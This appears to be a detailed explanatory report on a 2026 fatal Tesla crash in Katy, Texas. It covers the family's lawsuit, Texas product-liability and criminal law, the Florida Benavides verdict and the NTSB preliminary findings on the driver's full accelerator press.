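Later evidence supported the main figures. The affidavit, which drew on data investigators downloaded from the car, also recorded the pedal at 100% and the speed at 73 mph. The NTSB, citing data "recovered from the vehicle", reported the same pedal reading and a speed above 70 mph. The local outlet Covering Katy News wrote that the agency had "independently confirmed" the override.

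The three accounts are not fully independent. Tesla gave the sheriff's office its own data and is a party to the NTSB's investigation. All three accounts also probably depend on the same pedal sensor, so a fault in it could have made them all wrong. However, investigators reported no stuck accelerator or mechanical malfunction, and the car plainly accelerated hard. The simplest explanation is that the reading was correct and the driver's foot was on the pedal.

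No one else has publicly supported Elluswamy's claim that the accelerator pedal was still down after the crash. Neither the NTSB's report nor KPRC's detailed account of the affidavit mentions it. The data that federal rules require would not show it, because the required pedal readings stop at the start of the crash, according to CustomsMobile's *Data elements* (2025), an unofficial copy of the regulation. Tesla probably took the detail from its fuller logs or the snapshot. If the claim is correct, it fits a driver who was panicking or unconscious better than one who was still choosing to go faster.

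## The family's lawsuit against Tesla and the driver

Jennifer and Justin Barbour sued Tesla and Butler in Harris County's 61st District Court on Tuesday, 23 June, four days after the crash, according to Covering Katy News. ABC7 Chicago's *Family of woman killed when Tesla crashed into Texas home suing company* (2026) also gives Tuesday. Electrek's *Tesla sued over fatal crash in Texas home that killed 76-year-old woman* gives Monday, 22 June, which is probably a mistake, because Houston Public Media reported that the family's law firm, Zehl & Associates, had not filed by Monday afternoon and was aiming for Tuesday.

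Within two days, the lawyers amended the petition, the document that sets out a plaintiff's claims in a Texas court. Tesla had not responded in court by that Thursday afternoon.

### What the family alleges

The Barbours are suing for themselves and on behalf of Avila's estate. Jennifer Barbour can bring a wrongful-death claim for what she lost when her mother died. Texas limits this claim to the spouse, children and parents of the person who died, so the grandchildren Avila looked after cannot bring one. The estate has a survival claim, which covers what Avila could have sued for had she lived, such as her pain and medical bills. Justin Barbour is also seeking damages for injuries to his neck, back and shoulders, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Tesla sued after Katy crash leaves 76-year-old woman dead* (2026).

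The family accuses Butler of negligence and gross negligence in how he drove. They accuse Tesla of selling a car with defectively designed driver assistance and of failing to warn owners about its limits. They allege that the software did not detect the end of the street or the house, and that the car did not properly monitor whether Butler was paying attention. They also say Tesla's marketing exaggerated what the software could do and played down the need for constant supervision.

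As an alternative, the family alleges "sudden unintended acceleration", meaning that the car sped up without a command from the driver. Plaintiffs can plead competing explanations at this stage and drop one later.

If the software missed the end of the street, that alone would not explain why the car accelerated to 73 mph. Unintended acceleration would explain the speed, but the pedal reading of 100% and the sheriff's finding of no mechanical malfunction are evidence against it.

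Chris Adkins, one of the family's lawyers, called Tesla's account "a little bit fishy" and argued that Butler should have had a shattered leg if he had kept the pedal down throughout the crash. This is a fair challenge to Tesla's claim about the moments after impact, although a driver can survive a severe crash without breaking a leg. The argument does not affect the pedal reading from before the impact.

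The family wants more than $1 million, plus punitive damages. Texas requires most plaintiffs to choose from a few broad ranges when they sue, and "over $1 million" is the highest, so the figure is not an estimate of the family's losses.

They also demanded that Tesla preserve the car, its event data recorder, its logs, its camera footage and a record of its software versions.

### After the criminal charge

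When prosecutors charged Butler with manslaughter in July, the family's lawyers told Fox 26 Houston that the decision "does not change our approach to this case". They said they would "follow the facts wherever they lead", which left open how much they would blame Tesla.

A conviction would help the family's case against Butler, but it could also help Tesla argue that he deserves nearly all the blame. The criminal case may also slow the civil one, because Butler can refuse to give answers that might incriminate him.

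News outlets appear to have reported no ruling, settlement or trial date in the family's suit as of early December 2026. The suit will probably stay in state court. A company can often move such a case to federal court when the two sides come from different states, but the Barbours, Butler and Tesla are all based in Texas.

### Proving a defective design in Texas

Most of the relevant rules are in the Texas Civil Practice and Remedies Code. To win on a design defect claim, the family must prove that the design was unreasonably dangerous, that a safer alternative existed and that the defect caused the death. They must show that each is more likely than not, a much lower standard than prosecutors must meet.

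A safer alternative design must be one that would probably have prevented the injury or greatly reduced its risk without making the product much less useful. It must also have been technically and economically feasible when the product left the maker's control. Someone who falls from a slipping ladder, for example, might argue that rubber feet would have held it in place, that the maker could have afforded them, and that the ladder would have worked just as well with them.

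Tesla keeps updating its cars' software after it sells them, so the lawyers could argue over whether to judge the design as of the sale in 2025 or as of the last update before the crash.

The family will also need an alternative design that fits what happened. Geofencing, which blocks a feature outside approved areas, would be a weak choice because Tesla intends FSD for residential streets. Better driver monitoring would have saved Avila only if inattention led Butler to press the accelerator. A limit on the accelerator would address the recorded cause more directly, if Tesla could feasibly have provided one. News accounts of the petition do not mention such a limit, though the lawyers may be able to amend the petition again.

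Under Texas law, a defect is a cause of an injury if it was a substantial factor in the injury and the injury would not have happened without it. An injury can have more than one such cause. Pressing the wrong pedal would therefore be a complete defense for Tesla if it was the only legal cause of Avila's death, but a jury could find that the driver made a mistake and that a defect contributed to the mistake or to the death. The Next Web's *Tesla sued over fatal Texas crash the driver says happened on Autopilot* (2026) goes too far in saying that pressing the wrong pedal "would normally be a complete defence".

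The failure-to-warn claim does not require the family to prove that an alternative design existed. The family could point out that Tesla has given Dutch owners a fuller warning about pressing the accelerator during FSD than it gave in an American manual. However, Texas does not generally require warnings about obvious dangers, and drivers know that the accelerator makes a car go faster. A warning would also do little to help someone who thought he was pressing the brake.

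Texas gives manufacturers some protection if a product met a mandatory federal safety standard that covered the risk in question. Tesla would struggle to use this protection against the claim about driver monitoring, because no federal standard covers driver monitoring.

### How a jury would divide the damages

If the family proves its case against both defendants, the jury assigns each a percentage of the responsibility. A defendant assigned 50% or less normally pays only its own share of the compensatory damages, which cover the family's losses, but one assigned more than 50% can be liable for all of them.

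If a jury set those damages at $10 million, the table shows the most the family could collect from each defendant under hypothetical splits of responsibility.

| Tesla's share of fault | Butler's share of fault | Most Tesla could pay | Most Butler could pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | $0 | $10 million |
| 20% | 80% | $2 million | $10 million |
| 50% | 50% | $5 million | $5 million |
| 60% | 40% | $10 million | $4 million |

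The family could not collect more than $10 million in total. In the last example, if Tesla paid the full amount, it could try to recover $4 million from Butler.

The split matters because few individuals could pay millions of dollars, even with insurance. If Tesla's share were 20%, the family might get $2 million from the company and only a small part of the rest from Butler. If Tesla's share rose from 50% to 51%, the most it could owe would double, from $5 million to $10 million.

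### Punitive damages

Punitive damages are meant to punish and deter, and Texas makes them harder to win than compensatory damages. The family would have to prove fraud, malice or gross negligence by "clear and convincing" evidence, and the jury would have to be unanimous.

Gross negligence requires an extreme risk of serious harm, and the defendant must have actually known about the risk and gone ahead anyway. Showing that Tesla should have known would not be enough.

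The family argues that Tesla did know, citing earlier investigations, recalls and lawsuits, as well as a 2023 Washington Post analysis that linked at least 17 fatal incidents to Autopilot. Tesla can answer that the analysis is older than Butler's car, and that knowing Autopilot sometimes misses obstacles doesn't mean it knew that FSD leads drivers to floor the accelerator.

Texas also usually caps punitive damages. For each defendant, the cap is twice the economic damages plus up to $750,000 of the noneconomic damages, or $200,000, whichever is greater. Economic damages cover financial losses, such as medical bills, repairs and the value of the childcare Avila provided. Noneconomic damages cover losses such as grief and pain.

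If $2 million of the $10 million in the example were economic, the cap would be $4.75 million, assuming the court counted the full economic loss. For a punitive award to reach $200 million, as it did in Florida, the economic losses would have to be nearly $100 million. The family is therefore very unlikely to win anything close to the Florida award, even if a jury is just as angry with Tesla.

### *Benavides v. Tesla*: the crash in Key Largo

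On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Model S toward a T-intersection in Key Largo, Florida, a few miles from his home. The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), the pretrial ruling in the case by the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, describes the crash in detail.

McGee had turned on Autopilot, which limited the car to 45 mph on that road. He pressed the accelerator and raised the speed to 62 mph while the software kept steering. He never pressed the pedal more than 20% of the way. About a minute before the crash, the car displayed a warning that cruise control would not brake.

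McGee then dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but it sounded no alarm and did not brake. It went through the intersection and hit the Tahoe, which struck two people standing outside. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured.

McGee told the emergency operator, "Oh my God, I wasn't looking." He later said he had understood it was his job to watch the road but had also believed the car would stop for a parked vehicle.

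### Why the jury could blame Tesla as well

Benavides Leon's family sued Tesla in 2021, and Angulo sued the following year. Before the trial, Judge Beth Bloom dismissed their claims of defective manufacture and negligent misrepresentation. She let the design and warning claims go to a jury, along with the request for punitive damages. Fortune (2025) reported that she wrote that a jury could find Tesla had shown "reckless disregard of human life".

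The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should have included three features, which the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed in support of Tesla, lists as follows:

- geofencing to keep drivers from using Autopilot on roads like that one
- a camera to check that the driver was watching the road
- automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane

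The evidence on driver monitoring was especially damaging. At the time, Tesla checked drivers' attention by sensing force on the steering wheel. In the three months he had owned the car, McGee had received 23 "strikeouts," which locked him out of Autopilot. He often got around the lockout by pulling over, shifting into Park and back into Drive, and turning Autopilot on again. He had done this once on the day of the crash, and one more warning would have locked him out again.

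Alan Moore, an engineer who testified for the plaintiffs, said that a one-week suspension would have prevented the crash because McGee would either have lost access to Autopilot or paid more attention under the threat of losing it. Tesla objected that Moore's evidence about driver behavior came from informal conversations with owners. Bloom allowed the opinion and noted that Tesla had since adopted such a policy, which undermined its claim that no evidence showed a suspension would change behavior.

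The argument about marketing was less well supported. The plaintiffs cited a Tesla video with the message that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons", and Musk's 2017 prediction that owners would be able to sleep in their cars in about two years. NHTSA had also criticized the name "Autopilot" for suggesting that drivers were not in control.

But there was no evidence that McGee had seen the video, and he said Musk's statements had not affected his decision to buy the car. Mary Cummings, another expert for the plaintiffs, acknowledged that she had no study showing that the name confused drivers. In a survey Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers, or 7%, thought the car could drive itself. Even that share could mean many dangerous drivers across a large fleet.

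Tesla's main defense was that McGee alone caused the crash. The plaintiffs' experts conceded that he might have been looking for his phone even without Autopilot, and that switching Autopilot off would not have stopped him from pressing the accelerator. The plaintiffs replied that Tesla could still share the blame for the mistake McGee admitted making, because Autopilot encouraged complacency and so made his carelessness foreseeable.

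### The $243 million judgment

In August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It set compensatory damages at about $129 million and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. The $243 million judgment consists of the punitive damages and Tesla's share of the compensatory damages, about $43 million. McGee had settled separately with the plaintiffs. Tesla had refused an offer to settle for $60 million, about a quarter of the judgment, according to Fortune (2025).

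After an independent researcher recovered the collision snapshot that Tesla had denied having, the judge penalized the company in October 2025 for "willful" and "deliberate" violations, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. This history helps explain why the Barbours' lawyers demanded so early that Tesla preserve its records.

Tesla (2025) asked Bloom to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, arguing that the car was not defective, that McGee was the sole cause, and that the jury should not have heard Musk's statements or the evidence about the missing data. Bloom refused in a ruling dated 20 February 2026. She wrote that the trial evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

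### The appeal

Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. Several outside groups filed briefs supporting it on 9 July.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and three other business associations argue that a driver's misuse does not make a reasonably safe product defective. They say that no car sold in 2019 could have prevented the crash, and that braking for hazards outside the lane could have made cars stop suddenly for objects that were not there. They also warn that companies will leave out useful safety technology if juries punish them for not adding more.

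This argument is stronger for automatic braking than for geofencing. The plaintiffs' experts testified that General Motors was already geofencing its Super Cruise system in 2019. Such a limit would have kept Autopilot off McGee's road, but he still might not have watched where he was going.

The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that a $200 million punishment makes no sense when the jury held the driver mainly responsible. But the share of fault doesn't determine whether punishment is needed, because a company could cause a third of a harm through reckless conduct while the driver caused the rest through ordinary carelessness.

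Tesla also argues that the $200 million punitive award is too large. Florida law generally limits punitive damages to three times compensatory damages. Tripling the full $129 million in compensatory damages gives $387 million, well above the punitive award. Tesla and the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia say the court should instead triple only Tesla's share of the compensatory damages, which would reduce the punitive award to about $128 million.

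In August 2026 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) still listed the appeal as pending, and the court does not appear to have ruled by early December. Its decision will not bind the judge in Harris County, who must apply Texas law. The jury verdict does not set a legal precedent either, although Electrek calls it "the Florida precedent". It does show that a jury can divide the blame this way, and it may influence what both sides would accept in a settlement.

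### Comparing Katy with Key Largo

| | Key Largo, 2019 | Katy, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Autopilot | FSD (Supervised) |
| Was the road suitable, according to Tesla? | No | Yes |
| Accelerator | Up to 20% | 100% |
| Speed | 62 mph | 73 mph |
| Main check on the driver | Force on the steering wheel | Cabin camera |
| Known history of warnings | 23 strikeouts in three months | None made public |
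| Did the car detect the end of the road? | Yes | Not publicly known |

Tesla's best argument for distinguishing this case from McGee's is how the accelerator was used. McGee pressed it lightly to go faster and then relied on the car while he looked for his phone, whereas Butler's car recorded the pedal as fully pressed. Nkozi Knight wrote in a comment on Marquette Law School's post about the crash that "full accelerator input is not passive supervision". On this view, Tesla's software was no longer responsible for the speed, and any shortcomings in how it monitored the driver or the road are secondary.

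Most of the other differences also favor Tesla. It intends FSD for residential streets, and it has since added a cabin camera, longer suspensions and the word "Supervised". Tesla had recorded repeated misuse by McGee, but no public evidence shows that it had recorded the same of Butler.

The family can still cite similarities to the Florida case. Both drivers were using Level 2 software and pressed the accelerator, and both cars went straight where the road ended and hit a large, stationary object. The Florida jury did not accept that the driver's use of the pedal cleared Tesla. If the logs show that Butler's car also detected the end of the road and gave no warning, the cases would look more alike.

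The complacency argument may be stronger for FSD than for Autopilot, because FSD does more of the driving and had taken Butler through several deliveries that day. Electrek suggests that the car did something unexpected near the turn and that Butler, out of practice at taking over, hit the wrong pedal. That would connect the design to the crash, but it is a guess about what Butler was thinking. The family would need evidence for it from the logs or from Butler himself.

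The marketing claim needs similar evidence. "Full Self-Driving" is arguably a stronger promise than "Autopilot" was, but the family must show what Butler believed and how that belief contributed to the crash. In October 2026, a federal appeals court undid a class action accusing Tesla of misleading consumers about self-driving, according to Law360's *Transpo Tracker*. That decision does not settle the Barbours' claim, which concerns a death, but it shows that suits over Tesla's marketing can fail.

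On the public evidence, the Barbours have a harder case against Tesla than the Florida plaintiffs did, but it may never reach a jury. Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026) reported in September that Tesla had settled several fatal-crash suits since the *Benavides* verdict, including another over an Autopilot death. A settlement could pay the family sooner and spare them a trial, but Tesla might never have to show the car's full logs in open court.

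## The manslaughter charge and the reconstruction of the last minute

Sheriff's deputies arrested Michael Butler on 1 July, twelve days after the crash. He is charged in Harris County's 208th District Court with one count of manslaughter, a second-degree felony that carries two to 20 years in prison in Texas, according to Electrek.

Investigators set out their evidence in an affidavit, a sworn statement that police use to show a judge there is probable cause for an arrest. It gives only the investigators' side, and Butler's lawyer has not yet had a chance to challenge it at trial, so its claims about Butler's conduct are allegations.

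Prosecutors asked for a $200,000 bond. In their motion, they alleged that Butler had driven at 73 mph "past a group of young children" while "completely sober, awake, and alert", Covering Katy News reported. On 2 July a judge set the bond at $150,000. A bond is meant to ensure that a defendant returns to court, so the amount is not a good measure of the strength of the evidence. If Butler posted bond, he would have to wear an ankle monitor and could not drive, according to Reuters' *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter over crash into Texas home* (2026).

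### From the last delivery to the house

No single news report gives the whole sequence in the affidavit. Together, KPRC (2026), Fox 26 Houston and ABC7 Chicago's *Man charged with manslaughter after Tesla crashes into Texas home, killing woman* (2026) describe it as follows:

1. At about 8:02 p.m., Butler finished what appears to have been his last DoorDash delivery. On video he looked alert and walked normally back to the car.
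2. With FSD engaged, the car slowed almost to a stop at a stop sign. Butler pressed the accelerator, and the car rolled through.
3. On Rose Hollow Lane, FSD signaled a left turn onto Park Brush Lane, and the steering wheel began turning left.
4. Butler pressed the accelerator again. The wheel turned right, and the car continued toward the end of the street.
5. The pedal reading climbed to 100% and the car reached 73 mph.
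6. The car hit the curb at the Barbours' driveway, went airborne and crashed through the front of the house.

The NTSB puts the crash at about 8:03 p.m., so the drive from the last delivery took roughly a minute. Many reports noted that Butler never touched the brake pedal in the final minute. FSD was doing the braking for most of that time, and a driver using it normally has no reason to press the pedal, so his not braking is evidence against him only for the last several seconds.

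The second press is the important one. TechSpot reports that Butler pressed the accelerator several times in the neighborhood, and FSD owners commonly press it at stop signs, as he did. On its own, the press at the stop sign would have been, at worst, a minor traffic offense.

The steering could matter as much as the pedal. If Butler turned the wheel to the right himself, he was probably conscious a few seconds before the crash. The steering data investigators downloaded may show whether he did. ABC7 Chicago reports that Butler did not try to turn away from the house.

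### What happened in six seconds

News outlets disagree about the timing of the final press of the pedal. Electrek wrote that Butler held the pedal to the floor for about six seconds. Fox 26 Houston wrote that the pedal reached 100% "within six seconds", and ABC7 Chicago gives a similar version. KPRC reports that investigators accuse Butler of having "steadily increased pressure" on the pedal, but it does not mention six seconds.

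The gradual version has more support, but all of these accounts are reporters' paraphrases. Two of the outlets quote the phrase "pedal to the metal" from investigators, which fits either version.

The public accounts do not give the car's speed when the final press began, but a car starting a turn into a residential street might be going 15 mph. Accelerating evenly from 15 to 73 mph in six seconds would take roughly 0.44 g, where 1 g is the acceleration of a falling object. The car would have averaged 44 mph and covered about 390 feet.

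The result does not depend heavily on the starting speed:

| Speed when the press began | Average acceleration | Distance covered in six seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 5 mph | 0.52 g | 340 feet |
| 15 mph | 0.44 g | 390 feet |
| 25 mph | 0.36 g | 430 feet |

This is hard acceleration, which a conscious driver would feel immediately as a push into the seat. The car was easily capable of it, since Tesla advertised 0-to-60 mph times of about three to five seconds for the 2025 Model 3, depending on the version. The slowest version would have needed the pedal near the floor for most of the six seconds, while the fastest could have done it with a lighter press. News accounts do not identify Butler's version.

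If the pedal instead took six seconds to reach the floor and then stayed there, the car accelerated for longer and travelled farther. Investigators could test this by measuring the distance from Park Brush Lane to the driveway and comparing it with the speed data and the video.

In the 15 mph example, the car would have stopped in the street if Butler had fully applied the brakes within four seconds. At that point it would have been going about 54 mph, with about 185 feet left before the curb, and hard braking on dry pavement stops a car from that speed in roughly 120 feet. Half a second later, it would have been nearly too late to stop, although braking would still have reduced the force of the crash.

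A car's kinetic energy rises with the square of its speed, so at 73 mph the Tesla had about six times as much as it would have had at the 30 mph limit. A car would gain that much energy in a fall of nearly 180 feet, compared with 30 feet for a car at the limit.

### Recklessness and negligence in Texas

Under the Texas Penal Code, manslaughter means recklessly causing a person's death. To be reckless, a person must know about a "substantial and unjustifiable" risk and consciously disregard it. Disregarding the risk must also be a gross deviation from the care an ordinary person would take.

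Criminal negligence involves the same kind of risk and the same gross deviation, but the person fails to notice the risk when he should have. Causing a death this way is criminally negligent homicide, which normally carries 180 days to two years in a state jail. Ordinary carelessness can make a driver liable for damages in civil court, but it is not enough for either crime.

Suppose two drivers run the same red light and each kills a pedestrian. One saw the light and sped up to beat the cross traffic, which was reckless. The other was adjusting the radio and never saw it. That was negligent, and a jury would have to decide whether the lapse was bad enough to be a crime.

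Prosecutors do not have to prove that Butler meant to hurt anyone or knew that someone was in the front room. Anyone who knowingly drives at 73 mph toward the end of a residential street is aware of a serious risk to life, but it is harder to prove that Butler knew he was driving that way.

| What a jury might conclude | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Butler meant to accelerate hard and knew the danger | Manslaughter |
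| He was distracted and did not realize what his foot was doing | Criminally negligent homicide if the lapse was a gross deviation, otherwise neither crime |
| He meant to brake and pressed the wrong pedal | Probably not manslaughter, and possibly no crime |
| He was unconscious | Usually no crime, because Texas requires a voluntary act |

According to KPRC, investigators allege that Butler was reckless in accelerating to an excessive speed, failing to brake, leaving the road and crashing into the house. Only the acceleration could show a conscious choice, and only if he intended it, because the other three could all result from a driver's mistake.

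Prosecutors could also point to his behavior earlier in the drive, such as rolling through the stop sign. Texas requires an indictment for a reckless crime to specify the reckless acts, so an indictment would show how much they rely on the earlier behavior. They would still have to connect those acts to Avila's death, and rolling through a stop sign would not by itself have sent the car into the house.

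### Was Butler conscious?

Butler told investigators that the last thing he remembered was driving on Highway 6 with FSD on. He also remembered changing the music and looking at the navigation screen, and then the crash. He told first responders that he had "passed out".

Butler's account is hard to reconcile with the video from 8:02 p.m. If his last clear memory was of Highway 6, he had also forgotten the delivery, when he was plainly awake, so the gap in his memory does not show that he was unconscious. People sometimes forget the minutes before a blow to the head, and Butler may have sincerely assumed that he had passed out. But no public account mentions a head injury, and deputies who spoke to him in the hospital described him as "awake, alert, coherent", according to Fox 26 Houston. He could also have been lying to avoid blame.

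The medical evidence makes a blackout less likely. Testing showed no evidence of a seizure, stroke or heart attack, and Butler denied having dizziness, blurred vision or headaches beforehand. ABC7 Chicago reports that he has no history of seizures.

These results do not rule out a blackout. A simple faint may leave nothing for a hospital to find, and test results can be normal soon after a seizure. Tests would not show whether he had fallen asleep either, though that would be surprising within a minute of walking back to the car. One witness described an apparent scream from the driver, which is better evidence that he was conscious at the end.

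Butler's lack of a seizure history could help prosecutors because it makes a sudden medical emergency less likely. But if he did have one, the same history could help the defense, because prosecutors would struggle to argue that he knew he was prone to seizures and was therefore reckless to drive at all.

Butler also tested negative for alcohol and common street drugs. The results support the prosecutors' description of him as sober and rule out the most familiar explanation for a high-speed crash in a neighborhood, but they do not show that he was paying attention. Such tests may also miss some prescription or over-the-counter drugs, including ones that cause drowsiness.

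His memory of changing the music complicates both sides' cases. If he was doing it just before the crash, he was not supervising the car properly, which weakens the case for blaming the software alone. But a driver looking at a touchscreen is less likely to have floored the accelerator on purpose, and distraction would fit criminal negligence better than recklessness. The published accounts do not give the time he changed the music, so he may have done it well before the last delivery.

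### The car and the phone

Investigators found no stuck accelerator and no floor mat interfering with the pedal. They also consulted an investigator experienced in reconstructing Tesla crashes. None of this establishes why Butler pressed the pedal, because a car without a defect responds the same way to an accidental press as to a deliberate one.

Investigators also searched Butler's phone, with his written consent. According to Engadget's *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter for Texas crash that killed a woman* (2026), they found Google searches from May that described FSD as "too timid" or not aggressive enough, in one case for city driving. Electrek reports that prosecutors are using the searches as evidence that Butler overrode the software's speed on purpose.

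The searches are reasonable evidence about the accelerator press at the stop sign. They show that Butler found the software too slow in the city, and pressing the accelerator is the obvious way to speed it up. They may also show that he understood FSD well enough to be dissatisfied with particular parts of its driving.

The searches are much weaker evidence about the final press. Wanting a car to leave a stop sign sooner is very different from wanting it to do 73 mph toward a house. Someone who searches for "too timid" may just want to change a setting, such as the speed profile, to make the car drive faster. The complaint is also common. Electrek notes that the software is notorious for "phantom braking", when the car brakes for something harmless, such as a shadow.

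A defense lawyer could use the searches to suggest that Butler pressed the accelerator by accident. Electrek argues that drivers who often correct FSD's speed learn to keep a foot over the accelerator while the software steers. If Butler had this habit, an accidental press is more plausible.

In the family's civil case, Tesla could use the searches to dispute the claim that its marketing made Butler trust the software too much, because in them he complained about how it drove. The family could reply that he found it too cautious but still trusted it to drive while he changed the music.

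The public evidence strongly supports the claim that Butler pressed the accelerator, but the evidence that he was reckless is weaker. The strongest evidence of recklessness is how long the car accelerated. Several seconds is enough time for most alert drivers to realize that the car is speeding up and lift their foot. But a panicking driver who believes he is already braking may press harder, and the affidavit, as reporters describe it, contains no direct evidence of what Butler believed.

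### Earlier prosecutions

In October 2021, Los Angeles County prosecutors charged Kevin Aziz Riad with two counts of vehicular manslaughter. His Tesla, on Autopilot, had run a red light in Gardena, California, in 2019 and hit another car, killing two people. Krisher and Dazio (2022) reported for the Associated Press, in *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter over crash involving Autopilot*, that Riad appeared to be the first person in the United States to face a felony charge over a fatal crash in which the driver was using a partially automated driving system. He first pleaded not guilty, but in 2023 he changed his plea to no contest, and a judge sentenced him to probation.

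The driver in that case had let the software carry on when he should have stopped it. In Katy, Butler is alleged to have overridden the software and caused the dangerous speed himself, so the case is more like an ordinary speeding prosecution. Prosecutors must show that Butler pressed the pedal knowing what he was doing, but they do not need to persuade a jury that trusting a driver-assistance system too much can be a crime.

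In Marquette University Law School's *Updates on the Latest High-Profile Tesla Crash*, a law professor writes that, to their knowledge, the Katy case is only the second criminal prosecution of a driver for misusing such a system. That count is probably too low. After a 2024 crash in Philadelphia that killed two people, Pennsylvania authorities charged a driver who had been using Ford's BlueCruise, another Level 2 system. The charge was driving under the influence, so the case did not depend on how she had used the software.

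In a related case, Uber's prototype driverless car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The safety driver, who was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary, was looking away. Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment and received three years of probation. Uber did not face criminal charges.

Neither the Gardena driver nor the Uber safety driver went to prison, but two cases from other states are a poor guide to what a Texas court would do. Both drivers also failed to intervene, which jurors may find easier to forgive than flooring the accelerator.

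Many drivers face much less than a manslaughter charge. George McGee, the driver in the *Benavides* case, paid a $1,000 fine, which a professor at Marquette University Law School calls "little more than a slap on the wrist". The professor welcomes the use of criminal law in Katy because these crashes raise hard questions about how much responsibility drivers should take for software they may not fully understand.

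A reasonable counterargument is that prosecution can make drivers more careful about risks they know they are taking, but will do less to prevent crashes in which a driver presses the wrong pedal or misunderstands what the car is doing, because that driver did not choose to take the risk. Better design or training might prevent more of these crashes.

### The state of the criminal case

ABC News reported that Butler's arraignment, where he would hear the charge and could enter a plea, was due on 6 July. News outlets do not appear to have reported a plea. Covering Katy News reported that on 17 July he was still in jail because he had not posted the bond, and that his next court date was 10 August. The conditions for his release also barred him from drinking alcohol, possessing firearms, or leaving Harris County and its neighboring counties without permission.

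Butler's lawyer, Andrew Herreth, declined to comment to the same outlet in July. The defense does not appear to have publicly explained the pedal reading or said whether Butler still maintains that he passed out.

A Texas felony case normally needs an indictment from a grand jury, a group of citizens who decide whether there is enough evidence for a trial. As of early December 2026, news outlets appear not to have reported an indictment, a trial date or a verdict. The lack of an indictment would not be unusual, because Texas generally gives prosecutors at least 180 days from an arrest to obtain one. In this case, that period runs to 28 December.

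Butler may no longer be in jail. Texas law generally entitles a jailed felony defendant to a lower bond, or to release on a promise to return to court, if prosecutors are not ready for trial within 90 days. Butler's 90 days ended in late September.

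## The NTSB preliminary report and the question of why the pedal was pressed

The NTSB opened its investigation on 24 June, two days after NHTSA. It planned to examine the driver's engagement and performance and the software's performance, according to Bloomberg News' *NTSB Opens Probe Into Fatal Tesla Crash in Texas* (2026). Its preliminary report, published on 15 July, confirmed the main part of Tesla's account but did not explain why Butler pressed the accelerator. The answer could decide the criminal case and affect the family's suit against Tesla.

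### What the NTSB reported

The NTSB wrote that Butler had engaged FSD and then "manually overrode" it by pressing the accelerator to 100%, and that the car crashed at more than 70 mph, where the limit was 30. The road was dry and it was still light, so neither a slippery surface nor darkness explains why the car did not turn right at the end of the street.

The NTSB gave no probable cause. It also did not state who or what was steering, how long Butler held the pedal down, whether he braked or what the software was trying to do, although the affidavit had already made some of these details public.

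The NTSB also did not address why Butler pressed the pedal. "Manually overrode" could describe either a driver who accelerated on purpose or one who meant to brake and pressed the wrong pedal.

These gaps are normal at this stage. According to the NTSB's *Media Resources*, preliminary reports contain facts but no analysis, and the agency asks journalists not to use them to speculate about the cause.

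### How news outlets reported it

Some outlets kept to the facts. ABC News limited its headline, *Driver in deadly Tesla crash pressed accelerator to 100% before hitting house* (2026), to what the car recorded. Covering Katy News explained in *NTSB confirms Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving* that the report did not identify the cause of the crash.

Fortune went further, publishing the Associated Press story by Condon under a headline that described the car as "actually being steered by a human". Neither the story nor the NTSB's report supports this, because both concern the accelerator, not the steering. The trade publication Transport Topics ran nearly the same text under an accurate headline, "NTSB: full accelerator press preceded fatal Tesla crash in Texas".

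In the story itself, Condon wrote that the finding suggested the software "was not to blame". That is a reasonable inference about the speed, but it does not cover the steering or the possibility that the software did something that made Butler react.

The NTSB had neither cleared FSD in this crash nor named the driver as the cause, but The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home* stated that the finding "clears" FSD and that the NTSB had blamed the driver. CarComplaints' *Tesla Crashed Into House After Driver Pressed Accelerator Pedal* repeated the mistake of saying that the pedal "disengaged" FSD.

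Three weeks earlier, Notebookcheck had attributed the crash to a pedal mix-up in the full headline of *Tesla debunks deadly FSD incident story* (2026), which ends "as driver hit the gas instead of brakes". Tesla had said only that the driver pressed the accelerator, and the article's text called a mix-up only "not out of the question".

### From the preliminary report to a probable cause

NTSB investigators work in groups, and the head of each group writes a factual report. Tesla and the sheriff's office, as parties to the investigation, check those reports for accuracy. The parties cannot assign lawyers or other people in litigation roles, and the staff they assign report to the NTSB. The agency then places the factual reports in a public docket, according to the NTSB's *The Party System*.

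Tesla cannot take part in the analysis or help write the final report. It can propose safety recommendations and findings about the cause, which also go into the docket. Readers will be able to compare Tesla's explanation of the crash with the NTSB's. The Avila family has no equivalent role.

Parties must also be careful about what they publish. In 2018 the NTSB removed Tesla from its investigation of a fatal Autopilot crash in Mountain View, California, after the company released information about the crash. Elluswamy posted about the Katy crash two days before the NTSB opened its case, so his post did not raise the same problem.

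After gathering the facts, sometimes through a public hearing, NTSB specialists work out the sequence of events and draft a report that includes the probable cause. The board members then adopt the report at a public meeting, or the director of the relevant office approves it. On the agency's usual schedule, the Katy report would come out between mid-2027 and mid-2028. As of early December 2026, the NTSB does not appear to have published a docket or an update on the crash.

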